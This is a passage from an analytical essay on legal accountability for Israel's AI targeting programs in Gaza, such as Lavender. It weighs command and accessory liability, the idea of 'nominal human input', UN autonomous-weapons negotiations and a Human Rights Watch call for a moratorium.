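In Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer deny that Lavender created a responsibility gap, in which nobody involved had both the knowledge and the control needed to answer for a harm. They argue that people with legal duties made the important decisions at every stage. Programmers had to build in safeguards and choose training data that would limit false positives. Commanders had to supervise how officers used the program, and officers had to do everything feasible to verify each target.

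On this view, officials can't plead a lack of control when they chose not to use the control they had, and giving it up may itself break the law. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations, even if no court can work out which individual was at fault. Wiese and Langer think the main new problem is scale, because officials are tempted to skip the checking when a program flags thousands of people at once.

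Scharf and Bazzy, a law professor and a law student at Case Western Reserve University, instead see a growing "accountability chasm". They focus on criminal convictions, which often require more than a breach of duty. If an officer intended an attack but mistook a civilian for a fighter, a court would have to decide whether his reliance on the software was reasonable. The program may also have changed since the strike, leaving investigators unable to reconstruct how it reached its score.

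Prosecutors must also connect the accused person's conduct to the deaths. Scharf and Bazzy's article shows how hard this is. They write that roughly 25,000 deaths resulted from strikes on targets that AI systems had identified, but the supporting footnote gives a figure for targets, not for deaths traced to them.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because everyone in the chain could have breached a duty even if no court could convict any of them for a particular death. Wiese and Langer are right that the software did not relieve anyone of their duties, and their point about the state is especially strong because it doesn't depend on who knew what. But compensation from the state would not establish who made the decisions, and a case against any individual would still be hard to prove.

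### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that he failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), he must have had effective control over the subordinates. A military commander is liable only if he also knew or should have known about the crimes. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than the intent and knowledge that most war crimes require.

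The reported facts would meet much of this test. Commanders controlled the reviewing officers and reportedly knew that one name in ten was wrong. Scharf and Bazzy add that a commander has a duty to seek out reasonably available information. The army's decision to stop checking the results of strikes on junior suspects would therefore count against its commanders, since they could hardly use ignorance they had chosen as an excuse. Their slow response to the American warnings would also count against them.

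The difficult part is showing that a subordinate committed a crime. If the reviewing officer honestly and reasonably believed that the man was a fighter, the officer may not have committed one. If there was no crime, his commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat the software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to make sure developers had designed and tested it to comply with the law, monitor it, and stop it when it went wrong. Any punishment would fall on people. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders of a kind. These duties are sensible, but they don't solve the problem, since both writers accept that software has no intent and so can't be guilty of anything. A programmer who can't give orders or punish anyone also lacks the effective control that the doctrine requires.

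A charge of ordering a crime might fit the commanders better, because whoever set the limits and told officers to accept the list did more than fail to stop other people. The prosecutor would still have to prove that carrying out those orders was criminal.

Accessory liability covers people who contribute to a crime without committing it themselves. Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute applies to someone who helps a group with a common criminal purpose, either to further that purpose or knowing that the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used it to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had first charged him as a principal perpetrator. The judges found that he had given the attackers weapons and other support, knowing that crimes were likely.

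Scharf and Bazzy would apply this to programmers, procurement officers and commanders who knowingly helped to deploy a system with known risks, and would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". It would be fairly easy to prove that these people contributed and that some of them knew about the errors, but much harder to prove a common criminal purpose. A plan to kill fighters while accepting that some targets would be civilians is a criminal purpose only if the plan itself was unlawful, which is the main point in dispute.

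Scharf and Bazzy also sometimes relax the test to what a person "should have known", which goes beyond Katanga's case. The Rome Statute generally defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Being aware of a one-in-ten chance that a particular man is a civilian doesn't meet that definition. But when someone approved a list of thousands, some wrongly listed people were practically certain to die if the attacks went ahead. The case on knowledge is therefore stronger against those who approved the policy than against an officer who approved one name.

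They reject the simpler solution of strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault, because international criminal law treats fault as essential for serious crimes. Some scholars would come close to strict liability by using an extended form of "joint criminal enterprise", under which a member of a group is liable for foreseeable crimes by the others. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this doctrine in 1999, but the Cambodian tribunal rejected it and the ICC has not applied it.

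Scharf and Bazzy cite no prosecution over the use of Lavender or the Gospel, though military inquiries can remain secret. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegations centred on starvation and the denial of aid, but also included responsibility, as civilian superiors, for attacks directed at civilians. The court's public announcement did not mention targeting software.

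### "Nominal human input"

Seven months before the war, the State of Palestine (2023) submitted a paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons that contrasted meaningful human control with "nominal human input". Input is nominal if it brings no wider information to the decision and involves no further moral or legal reflection, so that the result is the same as if the person had not been there. One example is clicking to accept a target without considering what it is. Under the proposal, a weapon with only nominal input after activation would still count as autonomous. The paper proposes banning any autonomous weapon that targets people directly or that nobody can use with meaningful control.

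This is close to the what-if test. By that standard, the officer's check on Lavender's names was nominal when the target was a man, but not when it was a woman. The definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that select and attack targets by processing sensor data. In Gaza, other people checked the casualty estimate, planned the attack and flew the aircraft, so the whole Israeli process would meet that definition only if their inputs were nominal too.

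In *Algorithmic targeting*, Ismailovic (2025) applied the contrast to Gaza for GRIP, a Belgian peace research institute. She writes that Palestine introduced the term to describe the limited involvement of Israeli operators, but the 2023 paper shows that the term is older than the war. She also sees a paradox in verification, because fully checking the software's output would slow it until it lost its military usefulness. Her argument is persuasive for a target that may disappear in minutes, but less so for men the army was waiting to find at home.

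The idea has since entered the negotiations. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supports a UN expert group draft that covers weapons needing only nominal human input after activation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *General statement* (2024), delivered at the talks, urged states to specify what human control requires so that they could not settle for a nominal version. The State of Palestine later cited Gaza when it told states that meaningful control must apply to the use of force at all times.

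The formal process still deals mostly with autonomous weapons. On 2 December 2024, 166 states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), with 3 against and 15 abstaining. Stop Killer Robots has cited Israel's tools in Gaza while complaining that states had not begun negotiating a treaty. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could fail to cover programs like Lavender.

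### The call for a moratorium, and the objections

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch addressed that omission in a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva on military AI. With Stop Killer Robots, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had safeguards that excluded unreliable data and data collected in violation of human rights, kept the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and prevented anyone from automating life-and-death decisions in practice.

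Human Rights Watch also argues that an army can't excuse a missed precaution by citing time pressure that its own choice to use AI created. This argument would apply to the 20-second review.

The proposed ban would be harder to apply because it depends largely on what "basis" means. The IDF says that analysts independently verify every target, so it could claim that no AI system was ever the basis for a decision. Inspectors would need the army's review logs to test that claim. Human Rights Watch asks for immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force, but making an army disclose such records during a war would be difficult.

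The United States objects to human control as a legal standard. At the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it said that the term was new, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted it differently. It wanted the talks to detail the existing rules and specific measures to implement them. The point about interpretation is fair, since even philosophers who accept the tracking condition disagree about which reasons count. But the existing duty to do everything feasible to verify a target already supports much of the criticism of the short review. Human Rights Watch also wants states to spell out what current law requires, but thinks new rules may be necessary too.

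Limits on speed would conflict with one of the main reasons armies buy these systems. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025 and promoted as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Senior US officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the pace and scale of the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. A military could argue that a slower process would give its enemies time to escape or attack. This is a serious objection to a single speed limit for every kind of target, but a rule could set different limits for a rocket launcher and a man asleep at home.

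Some lawyers who want more accountability also have doubts about a new treaty. Scharf and Bazzy report that experts worry negotiations could reopen and weaken the Geneva Conventions, and note that states are increasingly reluctant to accept binding limits on national security. Scharf and Bazzy would rather have courts adapt existing doctrines. This would avoid the risk to the Conventions, but it would depend on a prosecutor bringing a case and obtaining the army's records.
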